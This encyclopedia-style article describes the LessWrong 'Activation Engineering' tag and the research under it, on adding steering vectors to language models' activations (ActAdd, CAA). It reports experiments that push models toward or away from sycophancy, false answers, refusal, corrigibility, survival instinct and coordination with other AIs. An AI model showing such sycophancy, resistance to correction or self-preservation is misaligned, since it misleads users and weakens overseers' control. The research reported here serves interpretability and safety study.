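# The Activation Engineering tag on LessWrong

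## What the tag is and what it contains

Activation engineering is a set of techniques for changing what a trained neural network does by altering the numbers it computes while it runs. The network's weights, the numbers learned in training, stay the same. In the most common form, a researcher computes a list of numbers called a steering vector and adds it to the network's internal state while it is processing a text. The model then writes more angrily, for example, or agrees less readily with the user. Alex Turner and several collaborators coined the term in May 2023 in a post on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. The forum now groups about a hundred posts under a tag of the same name.

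### How the tag works

A LessWrong tag is a label that groups posts on one topic. Its page has a short definition and a list of the posts. According to LessWrong's *Tagging FAQ*, any user can create a tag, edit its description or apply it to any post, although the site's team reviews new tags and makes the final decision. Applying a tag counts as a vote that it is relevant to the post. Other users can also vote for or against its relevance, and votes from users with more karma (reputation) count for more. The post keeps the tag as long as the vote total is positive.

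This relevance score is separate from the points readers give the post itself. LessWrong's *Quick Guide to Tagging* describes it as measuring both how much the tag applies and how well the post represents the topic. Tag pages sort by relevance by default, so a post with a modest number of points can appear near the top.

The same tag appears on the AI Alignment Forum, a smaller site for researchers working to make powerful AI systems safe. The LessWrong team runs both sites, which according to the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* share one codebase and one database. Anything posted on the Alignment Forum goes to LessWrong automatically, and Alignment Forum members can promote selected LessWrong posts to their site. The Alignment Forum had between 50 and 100 members when the FAQ appeared.

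David Udell wrote the tag's definition, which has not changed since 29 August 2023. He defines activation engineering as "the direct manipulation of activation vectors inside of a trained machine learning model", describes it as a potential way to steer behaviour, and contrasts it with two older methods, finetuning and prompting. Udell had worked with Turner on the project that gave the field its name.

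### Activations, weights and the residual stream

Suppose a single unit of a network multiplies its input by a weight of 3, so that an input of 2 produces an activation of 6. Prompting changes the input. Finetuning, which is further training, changes the weight, and with it the unit's response to every later input. Activation engineering keeps the input and the weight the same and replaces the activation of 6 with, say, 8 for this run only.

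Language models such as GPT-2 are transformers, and most of the posts under the tag assume some knowledge of how a transformer handles text. The model cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token position a vector, an ordered list of numbers. In GPT-2-XL, the largest version of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, each vector has 1,600 numbers. The model then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from the current vectors and adds the result back to them. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. If *x* is the stream just before a layer and *f(x)* is what the layer computes, the stream after the layer is *x + f(x)*.

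Inside each layer, attention heads carry information from one token position to another, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

Every layer works by adding to the stream, so a researcher can add a vector to it too. The steered stream is *x + cv*, where *x* is the original stream, *v* is the steering vector, and the coefficient *c* sets the vector's strength. The layer where the vector is added is called the injection layer.

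In a toy model with only three numbers per position, suppose the stream holds (2, −1, 4) at the token "dogs", just before layer 6. Without steering, layer 6 computes (1, 0, −2) from these numbers, and adding them to the stream gives (3, −1, 2). If the steering vector is (3, 0, −1) and the coefficient is 2, the researcher adds (6, 0, −2) to the stream, so layer 6 receives (8, −1, 2) instead. It will then compute something other than (1, 0, −2), and the change passes to every later layer. A coefficient of −2 would have pushed the stream the opposite way, to (−4, −1, 6).

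The arithmetic is trivial, but nobody can predict from it alone what the model will write, because that depends on how all the later layers respond. The method is based on the hope that some directions in this space of numbers, called feature directions, stand for recognisable concepts such as anger or weddings.

### What the definition leaves open

Read literally, Udell's definition covers much more than adding vectors. Setting an attention head's output to zero (ablation) and copying activations from one run of a model into another (patching) both manipulate activations directly. The definition does not require a language model. It does not even require an intention to steer, because the word "potentially" makes steering only a possible use of the technique. In practice, most posts under the tag are about adding vectors to a language model's activations.

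The definition is also narrower than the tag's contents, because some of the posts only read activations without changing them. This may be partly due to how related work uses its terms. In *An Introduction to Representation Engineering*, a post that carries the tag, Wehner (2024) treats "representation engineering", "activation steering" and "activation engineering" as names for the same thing, and counts both detecting concepts inside a network and controlling behaviour among its uses. Wehner and four co-authors (2025) later surveyed the academic work under the name "representation engineering" in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, drawing the same contrast with changed inputs and finetuning. Anyone searching for papers on the subject needs all three terms.

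The tagging FAQ gives a more mundane reason, which is that many people apply tags without reading the description, so that a tag can drift from its intended use. That has happened here to some extent. The highest-scoring entry from 2026 is a long general essay, *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*

### The posts

On 22 September 2026, LessWrong's *Activation Engineering* page listed 91 entries: one from 2022, 21 from 2023, 22 from 2024, 18 from 2025 and 29 from 2026. One title appears twice. The list is slightly incomplete, since LessWrong's index of all tags had counted 102 posts a month earlier. The tag is small compared with related tags in that index. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models, had 1,493 posts, and sparse autoencoders, a tool used in that study, had 211.

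Three of the entries are older than the phrase "activation engineering". The earliest, *Extracting and Evaluating Causal Direction in LLMs' Activations*, dates from December 2022, and the other two are posts from March 2023 about a network that navigates mazes. They are in the collection because people tagged them afterwards. According to a log on the AI Alignment Forum's *Activation Engineering* page, Udell applied the tag to new posts around August 2023, and Turner added one of the maze posts about a month later.

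The maze posts, *Maze-solving agents* and the longer *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, are among the few under the tag that don't involve language. Garrett Baker tried the same kind of vector addition on a network that classifies handwritten digits, and *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* examines a transformer that chooses actions in a simulated environment. Turner's group first got the idea to work on the maze network.

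Most of the tag is about steering language models. *Steering GPT-2-XL by adding an activation vector* coined the phrase "activation engineering", and *ActAdd* (2023) announced the paper that grew out of it. *Inference-Time Intervention*, from June 2023, used a similar addition to get more truthful answers. In posts from that summer, including *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering*, Nina Panickssery tried to make models less inclined to agree with whatever the user believes. *Steering Llama-2 with contrastive activation additions* followed in January 2024. Later posts apply steering to particular safety problems, such as when a model refuses a request, or whether it behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested.

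In another group of posts, an optimisation procedure searches for a vector that has some measurable effect, so the researcher doesn't choose prompts to define it. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* and its successor *Deep Causal Transcoding* look for vectors that bring out behaviours nobody specified beforehand. *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* reports surprisingly many vectors for a single behaviour. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* (Dunefsky, 2025) trains each vector on one example.

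Some entries are mainly meant to help other people do the work. *Implementing activation steering* is a practical guide, and *Auto-matching hidden layers in Pytorch LLMs* deals with the problem of finding the right layer in differently built models. Others discuss whether the work is worth doing. Chris Leong's question *What's the theory of impact for activation vectors?* (February 2024) drew twelve comments, and *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* (2024) doubts that current methods are reliable enough for practical use.

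The remaining posts overlap with the interpretability tag. *How well do truth probes generalise?* is about probes, small classifiers that detect a property such as truthfulness from a model's activations. Udell's *Sparse Coding, for Mechanistic Interpretability and Activation Engineering* is about breaking activations down into many separate directions, each ideally representing one concept. Sparse autoencoders are networks trained to do this. This work is closely connected to steering, because researchers can also steer a model by adding a direction they found while trying to understand it. That is a reason not to worry about the tag's drift from its definition, since applying the definition strictly would have excluded research that supplies many of the collection's vectors.

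### Authors and reception

Two people's work dominates the early part of the tag. Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, worked on the maze network, the GPT-2-XL post and the *ActAdd* paper, and later published *Steering Gemini with BiDPO*. These were mostly group efforts. *ActAdd* credits Turner with coordinating the work and securing funding, Lisa Thiergart with helping to manage the project, Monte MacDiarmid with running additional experiments and Gavin Leech with the technical writing. Udell and Ulisse Mini were the other authors.

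Panickssery has six single-author posts under the tag, all from July to October 2023. That is more than a quarter of the year's total. Older pages, including the tag's log, list Panickssery as Nina Rimsky, and both names appear in citations.

These eight posts had the most points in September 2026. The last column gives each post's position in the tag page's list.

| Post | Date | Points | Place on tag page |
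|---|---|---|---|
| *Steering GPT-2-XL by adding an activation vector* | May 2023 | 442 | 1 |
| *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* | March 2023 | 336 | 37 |
| *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* | April 2024 | 226 | 4 |
| *Inference-Time Intervention* | June 2023 | 195 | 32 |
| *Steering Llama-2 with contrastive activation additions* | January 2024 | 125 | 25 |
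| *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering* | July 2023 | 122 | 5 |
| *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* | July 2024 | 114 | 11 |
| *Deep Causal Transcoding* | December 2024 | 109 | 20 |

The table has no posts from 2025 or 2026. The median post from 2023 has 47 points and the median post from 2026 has 7, and 25 of the 29 posts from 2026 had no comments. Little of the gap in points is due to older posts having had longer to collect votes. In an older copy of the LessWrong listing, which ends in September 2025, the GPT-2-XL post already had 439 points. So the tag is gaining posts faster than before, but the typical post gets less attention. Points measure the interest of one forum's readers and are a poor guide to whether a result is right. This matters especially for the recent posts, since few readers have challenged them in public.

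### The 2023 list of open problems

On 24 July 2023, two months after the GPT-2-XL post, the field's founders invited others to work on its open problems. *Open Problems in Activation Engineering*, a shared document linked from a post under the tag, lists several dozen numbered questions and suggestions. Its introduction calls it an exercise in field building, and its approach is "Let's just try everything". Early items include playful challenges, such as making the model suddenly talk like a pirate or finding an addition that ruins its output whatever the input. They also include more serious questions, such as whether one addition steers reliably across many different inputs, and why some large coefficients damage the text while others do no harm.

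Several items concern better ways to obtain the vector. One suggestion is to average over many prompts that convey the same goal. Another is to use principal component analysis, a standard statistical method that finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and see whether adding those directions back has a meaningful effect. Dictionary learning, the approach behind sparse autoencoders, gets the strongest endorsement, with its value described as "unbelievably high".

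Other items concern measurement, a weak point of the early work. The document proposes comparing a model's scores with and without steering on 100 questions from each of various capability tests. It also calls for a more principled measure than counting wedding-related words in the output, and for software that supports newer models such as LLaMA-2.

The rest of the list covers ways to use steering to study models. Researchers could add different vectors at several layers or attention heads at once. They could also take a vector that works and trace which heads produce most of its effect, in the hope of finding a "wedding-topic" circuit (a set of components that together carry out one task). They could repeat the experiment on tiny models trained on children's stories, which are easier to analyze because they have only one or two layers. Thomas Kwa contributed some of the harder questions,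 including how too large a coefficient breaks a model and what researchers can learn about how a model combines concepts by combining several vectors.

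## How activation addition works

The method grew out of work in early 2023 by Turner's group on a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to steer a simulated mouse through random mazes towards a piece of cheese. The network is small, with about 3.5 million weights. It is convolutional, a type built for images, so it has no tokens or lasting residual stream. In training, the cheese was always in the top-right part of the maze. When it is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right anyway.

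### The cheese and top-right vectors

To make a "cheese vector", the group showed the network two pictures of the same maze with the mouse at its starting square, one with the cheese and one without. They recorded the activations about halfway through the network for each picture and subtracted the second set from the first, which left a vector of 32,768 numbers. When they subtracted that vector from the network's activations at every square of the maze, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese.

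At the starting square this result is trivial. Subtracting (cheese − no cheese) from the "cheese" activations leaves exactly the "no cheese" activations, so the network continues as if the cheese were absent. Once the mouse has moved to another square, this effect no longer follows from the algebra, but the vector still worked. It also worked in other mazes with cheese in the same place.

One of the group objected that if the idea were sound, there should be more than one such vector. Turner gave himself a day to find another, and the first thing he tried worked, although he had put the chance of that at 30%. Peli Grietzer, a collaborator, had noticed that the mouse was more drawn to the top right when an open path ran further into the corner. Turner edited a maze so that its path reached higher, then subtracted the original maze's activations from those of the edited one. Adding this "top-right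 vector" sent the mouse into the corner in mazes where it had stopped short before. A vector from one maze usually worked in others, though vectors from small mazes could cause strange routes in large ones. When Turner applied both changes at once, their effects roughly added up.

The effect of increasing the coefficient varied by maze. In some mazes it strengthened the pull towards the corner. In others the effect levelled off, and a large enough coefficient turned the mouse's choices into noise. The vectors also worked in only one direction. Subtracting the top-right vector did not keep the mouse away from the corner, and adding the cheese vector did not make it seek cheese more. Turner could not explain this ("I wish I knew why"). However, in a related network trained with cheese spread over a different area, adding the cheese vector did increase cheese-seeking in at least one maze.

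Subtracting the cheese vector, however, worked in nearly all of the 14 sister networks. One gave an ambiguous result, and another was not a real test because its mouse never went out of its way for cheese.

Turner conjectured that the same trick would work on language models. He put the probability at 35% on 4 March 2023 and at 65% five days later, after seeing further results and reading related work.

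### From two prompts to a steering vector

In GPT-2-XL, a pair of short prompts takes the place of the two mazes. The procedure, which the team named activation addition, has five steps:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in the property of interest, such as "Love" and "Hate", and pad the shorter one with spaces until both have the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the residual stream just before a chosen layer.
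3. Subtract the second recording from the first, position by position.
4. Multiply the difference by a coefficient.
5. Run the model on the user's prompt, add the result to the stream just before the same layer, starting at the first tokens, and let the model carry on as usual.

In symbols, the steered stream at position *i* is

*h′ᵢ = hᵢ + c (h⁺ᵢ − h⁻ᵢ)*

where *hᵢ* is the stream for the user's prompt, *h⁺ᵢ* and *h⁻ᵢ* are the recordings for the two contrasting prompts, and *c* is the coefficient. The steering vector here is really a short row of vectors, one for each position that the contrasting prompts cover.

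The team's standard example takes the activations for "Love" minus those for "Hate" and adds them before layer 6, with a coefficient of +5, on the prompt "I hate you because". GPT-2's tokenizer keeps "Love" whole but splits "Hate" into "H" and "ate", so "Love" needs a space after it to match the length. The software also puts a marker token at the start of every text.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
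|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's prompt | marker | I | hate | you | because |
| Added five times | marker | Love | space | | |
| Subtracted five times | marker | H | ate | | |

Nothing changes at position 0, because each position in GPT-2 draws only on itself and earlier positions, so the opening marker has the same activations in every text and cancels out. The stream at "I" gains five times the difference between "Love" and "H", and the stream at "hate" gains five times the difference between the space and "ate". The team adds nothing at "you" or "because". The attention heads in layer 6 and above carry the change forward to them, and the model predicts its next word from the stream at "because". GPT-2-XL continued "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen" without steering, and "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever" with it.

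The team adds the vector at the front of the prompt because adding it at the end often disrupts the completion. In one experiment, they added a "wedding" vector at the front, middle or end of a prompt and counted wedding-related words in 100 completions for each position. The averages were 0.70, 0.81 and 0.87, so later positions gave a stronger effect, but with the vector at the end, the text often broke down where the completion began. The most likely next words after "I went up to my friend and said" became "party", "ceremony" and "dress", which one commenter pointed out are sensible continuations of the word "wedding". The team guessed that the model has no time to recover from a change to the last position.

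The added vectors are large. At a coefficient of +1, the "Anger" minus "Calm" steering vector before layer 20 is already about as long as the residual stream vector it is added to. The team used +10, and estimated that the steering vector made up roughly nine-tenths of the input to later layers at the positions where it was added.

The choice of layer also mattered. "Love" minus "Hate" worked well at layer 6, but the team used later layers for more conceptual changes. "Bush did 9/11 because" minus a space, added before layer 23 with a coefficient of only +1, led the model to write that Barack Obama was born in a secret CIA prison.

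### Whether the prompts need to be paired

The arithmetic doesn't require a second prompt, but the team recommended one because, in their experience, adding "Love" alone worked less well and damaged the model's abilities more. They reported that even subtracting the activations for a space character helped.

A commenter tested whether pairing helps by generating completions with five times "Love" and with five times "Love" minus "Hate", then rating them without knowing which was which. The commenter rated "Love" alone more loving 15 times and the pair 12 times, and rated each more coherent 13 times. Turner replied that the evidence for pairing came from early tests, probably with other prompts, and that he had no experiment to cite. The later paper lists a failed "Love" vector without "Hate", but it used layer 10 and a coefficient of +3, so the missing word is not the only difference from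 the version that worked. The only blind comparison for this example found no benefit from pairing, but it relied on one person's rating of a few dozen completions and didn't test other vectors.

### The wedding tests

The team also measured how steering changed the model's predictions, because striking completions are easy to find among enough samples. Their main measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Adding a "weddings" vector should lower perplexity on text about weddings if the vector works, and raise it on text about other things if the vector damages the model.

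They asked GPT-4 to write summaries of recent trends in the wedding and shipping industries, split these into sentences, and ran each sentence through GPT-2-XL with and without the vector. The vector was " weddings" minus a space, with a coefficient of +1, and they tried adding it before each of the 48 layers. Perplexity on the wedding sentences fell at every layer except the first. But at layers earlier than 9, the vector made the model noticeably worse at predicting the shipping sentences. At layers 10 to 17, it lowered perplexity on the wedding sentences without raising it on the shipping sentences. A Wikipedia description of Macedonia and a recipe for vegan banana bread gave curves of the same shape as the shipping text.

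At layer 16, the coefficient could go up to about +3 before the model got worse at predicting unrelated text. Many of the examples the team showcased used larger values, and the team conceded that some of these had probably degraded the model.

A second vector, " worst", had a less precise effect. The team added it while the model processed 100 negative, 100 neutral and 100 positive reviews of a Las Vegas buffet restaurant. Perplexity fell most on the negative reviews, as the team had hoped, but from layer 4 onwards it also fell on the positive ones.

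To test whether activation addition is just an indirect way of adding a word to the prompt, the team compared adding the vector at layer 16 with putting the word " weddings" in front of each sentence. Each figure is the resulting perplexity divided by the unmodified model's perplexity, so a figure below 1 is an improvement.

| | Steering vector | Word in front |
|---|---|---|
| Wedding sentences | 0.875 | 0.890 |
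| Unrelated sentences | 0.994 | 1.132 |

The two did about equally well on weddings, but the extra word made unrelated text 13% more perplexing and the vector did not.

In another test, the team skipped the model's own processing of the words. Every token starts out as an embedding, a fixed vector that the model looks up before its first layer. They took the embeddings of "Anger" and "Calm" and added ten times their difference before layer 20. The completions were no angrier than usual, although the normal vector, recorded at layer 20, produced streams of abuse. The embedding vector may simply have been too small, since vectors are much smaller in the earliest layers. To test this, the team took a vector from just before layer 2 and enlarged it about 2.9 times to compensate. This made the text angrier, but less so than the normal vector did, and a slightly different prompt removed most of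 the effect.

Together these results show that much of steering's effect comes from what the first 20 layers compute from the word. Steering is not equivalent to inserting the word, and the word's embedding alone does not explain the effect. The tests do not show that steering works better than a good prompt. As the team acknowledged, someone who wanted text about weddings would ask for it in a sentence rather than just type "weddings" at the front.

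### Failures and selected examples

Turner had asked readers in advance to bet on whether a "speaking French" vector would work. The team spent about an hour looking for one and failed. The vector for "Je m'appelle" minus "My name is" produced English text that included "the 'appelle' is a mare".

A commenter then had more success with GPT-2-small, the smallest version of the model, by adding up vectors from sentences that begin in English and switch to French at different points. The output looked like French but made little sense. Turner tried the same vectors on GPT-2-XL. Adding them at layer 6 scattered a few French words through the text, and adding them at layer 20 made the model switch to French fairly quickly. He was sceptical of the approach because it stacked 56 additions and probably overwrote most of the stream's original contents. GPT-2 also writes poor French without any steering,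 so a better vector might not have helped much.

The team also tried to give the model a conditional instruction, to follow the word "goose" with a special phrase, using a vector from a sentence that stated the rule. Given a prompt about geese in New York's parks, the model produced gibberish. Steering could make a model bring up a topic whatever the prompt was, but not apply a rule.

Large coefficients had inconsistent effects. "Anger" minus "Calm" still gave readable text at +2,000, while a vector from "I talk about weddings constantly" broke the model at +100. Team member Ulisse Mini explained part of this in the comments. GPT-2 rescales the stream to a standard size before each layer reads it, so once the vector far outweighs the original contents, a bigger coefficient makes little difference. Turner concluded that the text stays readable if later positions did not need the lost information.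 The team did not test this, but it could explain the difference between the two cases, because "Anger" covers only two positions near the start of a long prompt, whereas the wedding sentence covers most of a short one.

For most of the published examples, the team generated three completions and showed the most compelling one. For the "Love" example that opens the post, they chose from thirty because they wanted a sharp change of sentiment without swearing. They also tried various prompt pairs until they found ones that worked. They disclosed all this, and other random seeds gave similar results. Still, the examples show what steering can do but can't be used to estimate how often it succeeds.

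### The dispute over novelty

The post called activation additions "a new way of interacting" with language models, and some readers objected. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who posts as Dan H, pointed to task arithmetic, which Ilharco and colleagues had published a few months earlier. In task arithmetic, researchers finetune a model on a task and subtract the old weights from the new ones. Adding the difference to the model's weights strengthens the behaviour, and subtracting it weakens the behaviour. Ilharco and colleagues had already used this to reduce toxic text. Hendrycks saw no strong reason to prefer activations to weights, and suggested that some hidden flaws, such as self-deception, might be easier to find in the weights.

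Another researcher thought the team had adapted well-explored ideas to a new use. Most of the earlier work was on images, but in this researcher's experience ideas usually transfer between images and text. In 2016, for example, Tom White computed a "smile vector" by subtracting the average internal representation of unsmiling faces from that of smiling ones, and added it to make other faces smile. White ran into a problem that applies equally to prompt pairs. Women smiled more often than men in the photographs, so the vector also made faces less masculine until White balanced the two groups.

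Turner replied that task vectors change the weights and require finetuning, which activation additions do not. He thought task arithmetic was exciting and had cited it in the maze work as a complementary technique. He accepted that his team was not the first to steer a language model by adding vectors to its activations. Subramani and two colleagues had done so in 2022 with GPT-2-small, but they used optimisation to find each vector. Turner claimed to be the first to do it without optimisation, which made it much quicker to try out ideas. The team also expanded the post's discussion of earlier work.

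The critics were right that vector arithmetic on a network's internal representations was old, and so was adding vectors to a language model. That leaves a narrower claim, that differences between a couple of ordinary prompts are enough to steer a language model. This was a useful discovery, partly because it made the technique so easy that anyone with a copy of the model could try it.

### The ActAdd paper

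In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues shortened the method's name to ActAdd and repeated the wedding test on sentences from 300,000 web documents, half of them wedding-related, with similar results. At the best layer, more than 90% of steered completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without steering. The team also checked for side effects with nearly 30,000 general-knowledge questions, and found that the wedding vector barely changed how often the right answer was among the model's top guesses.

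Later versions of the paper include two tests on models that were newer at the time, Meta's OPT and LLaMA-3. Both tests used "Love" minus "Hate". In one, the models continued prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, and an automatic classifier scored the toxicity. In the other, they continued film reviews, with the aim of reversing the review's sentiment.

| | OPT, unsteered | OPT, ActAdd | LLaMA-3, unsteered | LLaMA-3, ActAdd |
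|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (lower is better) | 0.134 | 0.112 | 0.114 | 0.108 |
| Negative to positive, success rate | 0.445 | 0.564 | 0.417 | 0.669 |
| Positive to negative, success rate | 0.175 | 0.432 | 0.138 | 0.268 |

Steering helped in every case but made the text somewhat less fluent. On the film reviews, a measure of how unnatural the text was rose by 1.5 to 3 times.

Turner and colleagues described these results as the state of the art for reducing toxicity and for turning negative reviews positive. The second claim depends on the model, since the score of 0.669 came from LLaMA-3, while the competing methods had used older models. On OPT, PREADD, which adjusts the model's word probabilities as it generates text, scored 0.624 to ActAdd's 0.564, though its text was far less fluent. For turning positive reviews negative, FUDGE scored 0.532 on OPT to ActAdd's 0.432, with nearly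 the same fluency.

The team also tried five of the original GPT-2-XL examples on an earlier LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters, using the same layers and coefficients. The vectors for love and praise worked. The other three failed: one for anger, one meant to move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, and one meant to stop the model from describing injuries.

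## Averaged vectors and the comparison with prompting and finetuning

A steering vector made from one pair of prompts captures every difference between them, including ones the researcher doesn't care about. In the summer of 2023, Nina Panickssery, then on a training programme for AI safety researchers, instead averaged over thousands of pairs to make a vector for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user whether or not the user is right.

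### The sycophancy posts

For *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering* (July 2023), Panickssery used Llama 2 7B, a Meta model with 7 billion weights, and prompts from a dataset by the AI company Anthropic. In one prompt, a computer scientist complains that private firms have too much influence on language research, then asks whether the model agrees. One copy of the prompt ends with "(A)", for agree, and the other with "(B)", for disagree. Panickssery recorded the residual stream at the last token of each copy, at layer 29 of 32, and averaged the difference between the two copies over 5,000 such pairs.

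These prompts are about opinions, but the vector also changed the model's answers to factual questions. Panickssery tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions and superstitions. Subtracting the vector made the answers more truthful, and adding it made them less so. For example, when asked what would happen if a penny dropped from the Empire State Building hit you, the model answered that you would be killed if the vector was added, but that you would be fine if it was subtracted. Panickssery concluded that agreeing with people's opinions and repeating their mistakes have a partly shared cause inside the model. Oddly, the effect was weaker on questions written to draw out sycophancy.

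The base model had no training as an assistant. In August, *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering* repeated the experiment on Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta had trained further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that rewards answers people rate highly. Adding the vector made this model more agreeable too, and it described eating dessert at every meal as "a great idea". Subtracting the vector occasionally caused factual errors, which Panickssery attributed to the model becoming more disagreeable in general.

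A commenter complained that most of the results weren't compared with an unsteered model. Panickssery ran the comparison and found that subtracting the vector had much less effect than adding it. This was awkward because the practical use of a sycophancy vector is to subtract it.

### Contrastive activation addition

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) turned the procedure into a general method, CAA. It starts from multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows the behaviour being studied and the other shows its opposite. One question about corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people change or correct it, asks whether the model consents to being changed so that it uses more slang. Answer A is yes and B is no.

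The researcher writes the question out twice, once ending in A and once in B, and runs the model on both. Everything before the letter is identical, so any difference in the activations at the letter comes from the choice of answer. The steering vector is the average difference over all the questions:

*v = (1/N) Σ [a(pᵢ, cᵢ⁺) − a(pᵢ, cᵢ⁻)]*

Here *N* is the number of questions, *pᵢ* is a question, *cᵢ⁺* is the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, *cᵢ⁻* is the other letter, and *a* is the residual stream at the answer letter in the chosen layer.

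Averaging keeps what the pairs have in common. If one pair gives a difference of (4, 3, −1) and another gives (4, −3, 1), the average is (4, 0, 0). The answer letters also differ in every pair, so their effect cancels only if the answer showing the behaviour is A about as often as B.

The researcher steers the model by multiplying the vector by a coefficient and adding it at every position after the user's prompt. ActAdd changed only the first few positions of the prompt. Turner pointed out that adding a constant vector is equivalent to changing one of the model's bias terms, which are constants a layer adds anyway, so steering requires no extra computation when the model runs. Making a vector took less than five minutes on one graphics processor.

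The team tried seven behaviours on the versions of Llama 2 Chat with 7 billion and 13 billion weights. The vectors were most effective at around layer 13 in the smaller model and layer 14 or 15 in the larger one. The team also compared the vectors with system prompts, which are standing instructions, here telling the model to show the behaviour. The figures below give the average probability that the larger model assigned to the answer showing the behaviour on 50 new multiple-choice questions.

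| Behaviour | Unmodified | Vector added | System prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Corrigibility | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination (making things up) | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Survival instinct | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
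| Refusing requests | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

The vector did better than the prompt on four behaviours and worse on three, and the combination was best on five. Sycophancy, the behaviour the project began with, was an exception, because adding the vector slightly lowered the score. Panickssery and colleagues conceded that better prompts might have closed the gap, but argued that steering has the advantage of not requiring a search for a good prompt.

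The team also removed the answer options and let the models reply freely, because a method that only changes which letter a model picks would be of little use. GPT-4 rated the replies for the behaviour. The paper reports that the vectors moved these ratings in the intended direction for all seven behaviours, but its detailed figures for the 7B model are less uniform. Adding the corrigibility vector raised the rating from 2.8 to 4.7, but the refusal vector had almost no effect, and subtracting the vector for coordinating with other AIs slightly raised that rating instead of lowering it.

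Panickssery and colleagues used MMLU, a test of general knowledge in 57 subjects, to check whether steering damaged the models' abilities. The unmodified 13B model gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.63, and the steered versions ranged from 0.57 to 0.65. They considered the differences insignificant. However, they had cut each question to two options, so guessing would score 0.50. Subtracting the hallucination vector lowered the average from 0.63 to 0.57, which removed nearly half of the model's margin over guessing.

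The hallucination vector also gave strange results in a separate test, which measured how often the models answered questions they should have rejected and how often they rejected questions they should have answered. On the 7B model, subtracting the vector reduced made-up answers but also caused some extra refusals. On the 13B model, the results showed no clear pattern. Turner, who wrote the January 2024 post announcing the work, captioned the charts "These graphs are crazy" and could not tell whether the analysis or the method was the problem.

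### The dispute over finetuning

The argument over whether steering adds anything to ordinary training began in the comments on Panickssery's August post, where Turner wrote that the vector seemed to have reduced sycophancy beyond what Meta's finetuning had achieved. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, asked how he knew that finetuning couldn't do the same. Greenblatt guessed that Meta had never tried to train sycophancy away, and that it would mostly disappear if the people rating answers were told to watch for it. Turner replied that he was making a different claim, that steering would still bring further improvement after finetuning.

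In the January 2024 post, the team tested this by finetuning one layer of the 7B model on the multiple-choice questions they had used to make the sycophancy vector. They trained one copy to pick the sycophantic answer letters and another to avoid them. Both copies behaved as trained on more than 95% of new questions. Claude 2, an Anthropic model, then judged what share of their free-form answers was sycophantic.

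| | Vector subtracted | No vector | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuned towards sycophancy | 6% | 12.5% | 32.5% |
| Not finetuned | 1% | 8% | 22% |
| Finetuned against sycophancy | 2% | 2% | 10% |

Finetuning alone increased sycophancy by 4.5 percentage points and the vector alone by 14, while the two together increased it by 24.5, so the effects stacked. In the test of reducing sycophancy, finetuning lowered the rate to 2% and the vector lowered it to 1%, which left almost no room for a combination to do better. One commenter thought this second result proved Greenblatt "spot on", since finetuning had basically removed the sycophancy and steering had added nothing measurable. Turner replied that he had predicted stacking, and that a test can't show whether the methods stack if each already reaches about zero. He offered to repeat the test on harder questions.

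Turner was right about the logic, but the post's summary had claimed that steering beat finetuning at making the model "more or less sycophantic", and the data supported only the claim about making it more sycophantic. Even that result looks fragile, because when the whole model was finetuned in the paper's own test to choose the letters of sycophantic answers, the sycophancy rating of its free answers fell from 0.58 to zero, and adding the vector afterwards left it at zero.

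The paper found that steering after finetuning had a further effect in both directions for three of the seven behaviours: corrigibility, hallucination and preferring immediate rewards. The hallucination result is less impressive because finetuning against hallucination had made the free answers worse. For immediate rewards, finetuning lowered the rating from 1.65 to 0.92, and subtracting the vector then lowered it to 0.20. However, subtracting the vector without finetuning also gave a rating of 0.20. Panickssery and colleagues had not tuned the training settings, and they acknowledged that steering would add less to a better-tuned version.

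Greenblatt also objected that nobody would normally train a model on letters to change how it writes. He expected finetuning to work better if done more naturally, for example with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer over another. He changed his mind on one point after Turner showed him results from another group, accepting that steering sometimes needs fewer examples than LoRA, a form of finetuning that uses less compute by training small added matrices.

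### The few-shot prompts

Turner had also predicted that steering would beat few-shot prompting, which puts worked examples in the prompt. On the 7B model, examples of sycophantic answers did almost nothing, while the vector had a clear effect. On the 13B model, one commenter read the charts as showing that the examples increased sycophancy more than the vector did. Even examples of non-sycophantic answers seemed to increase it.

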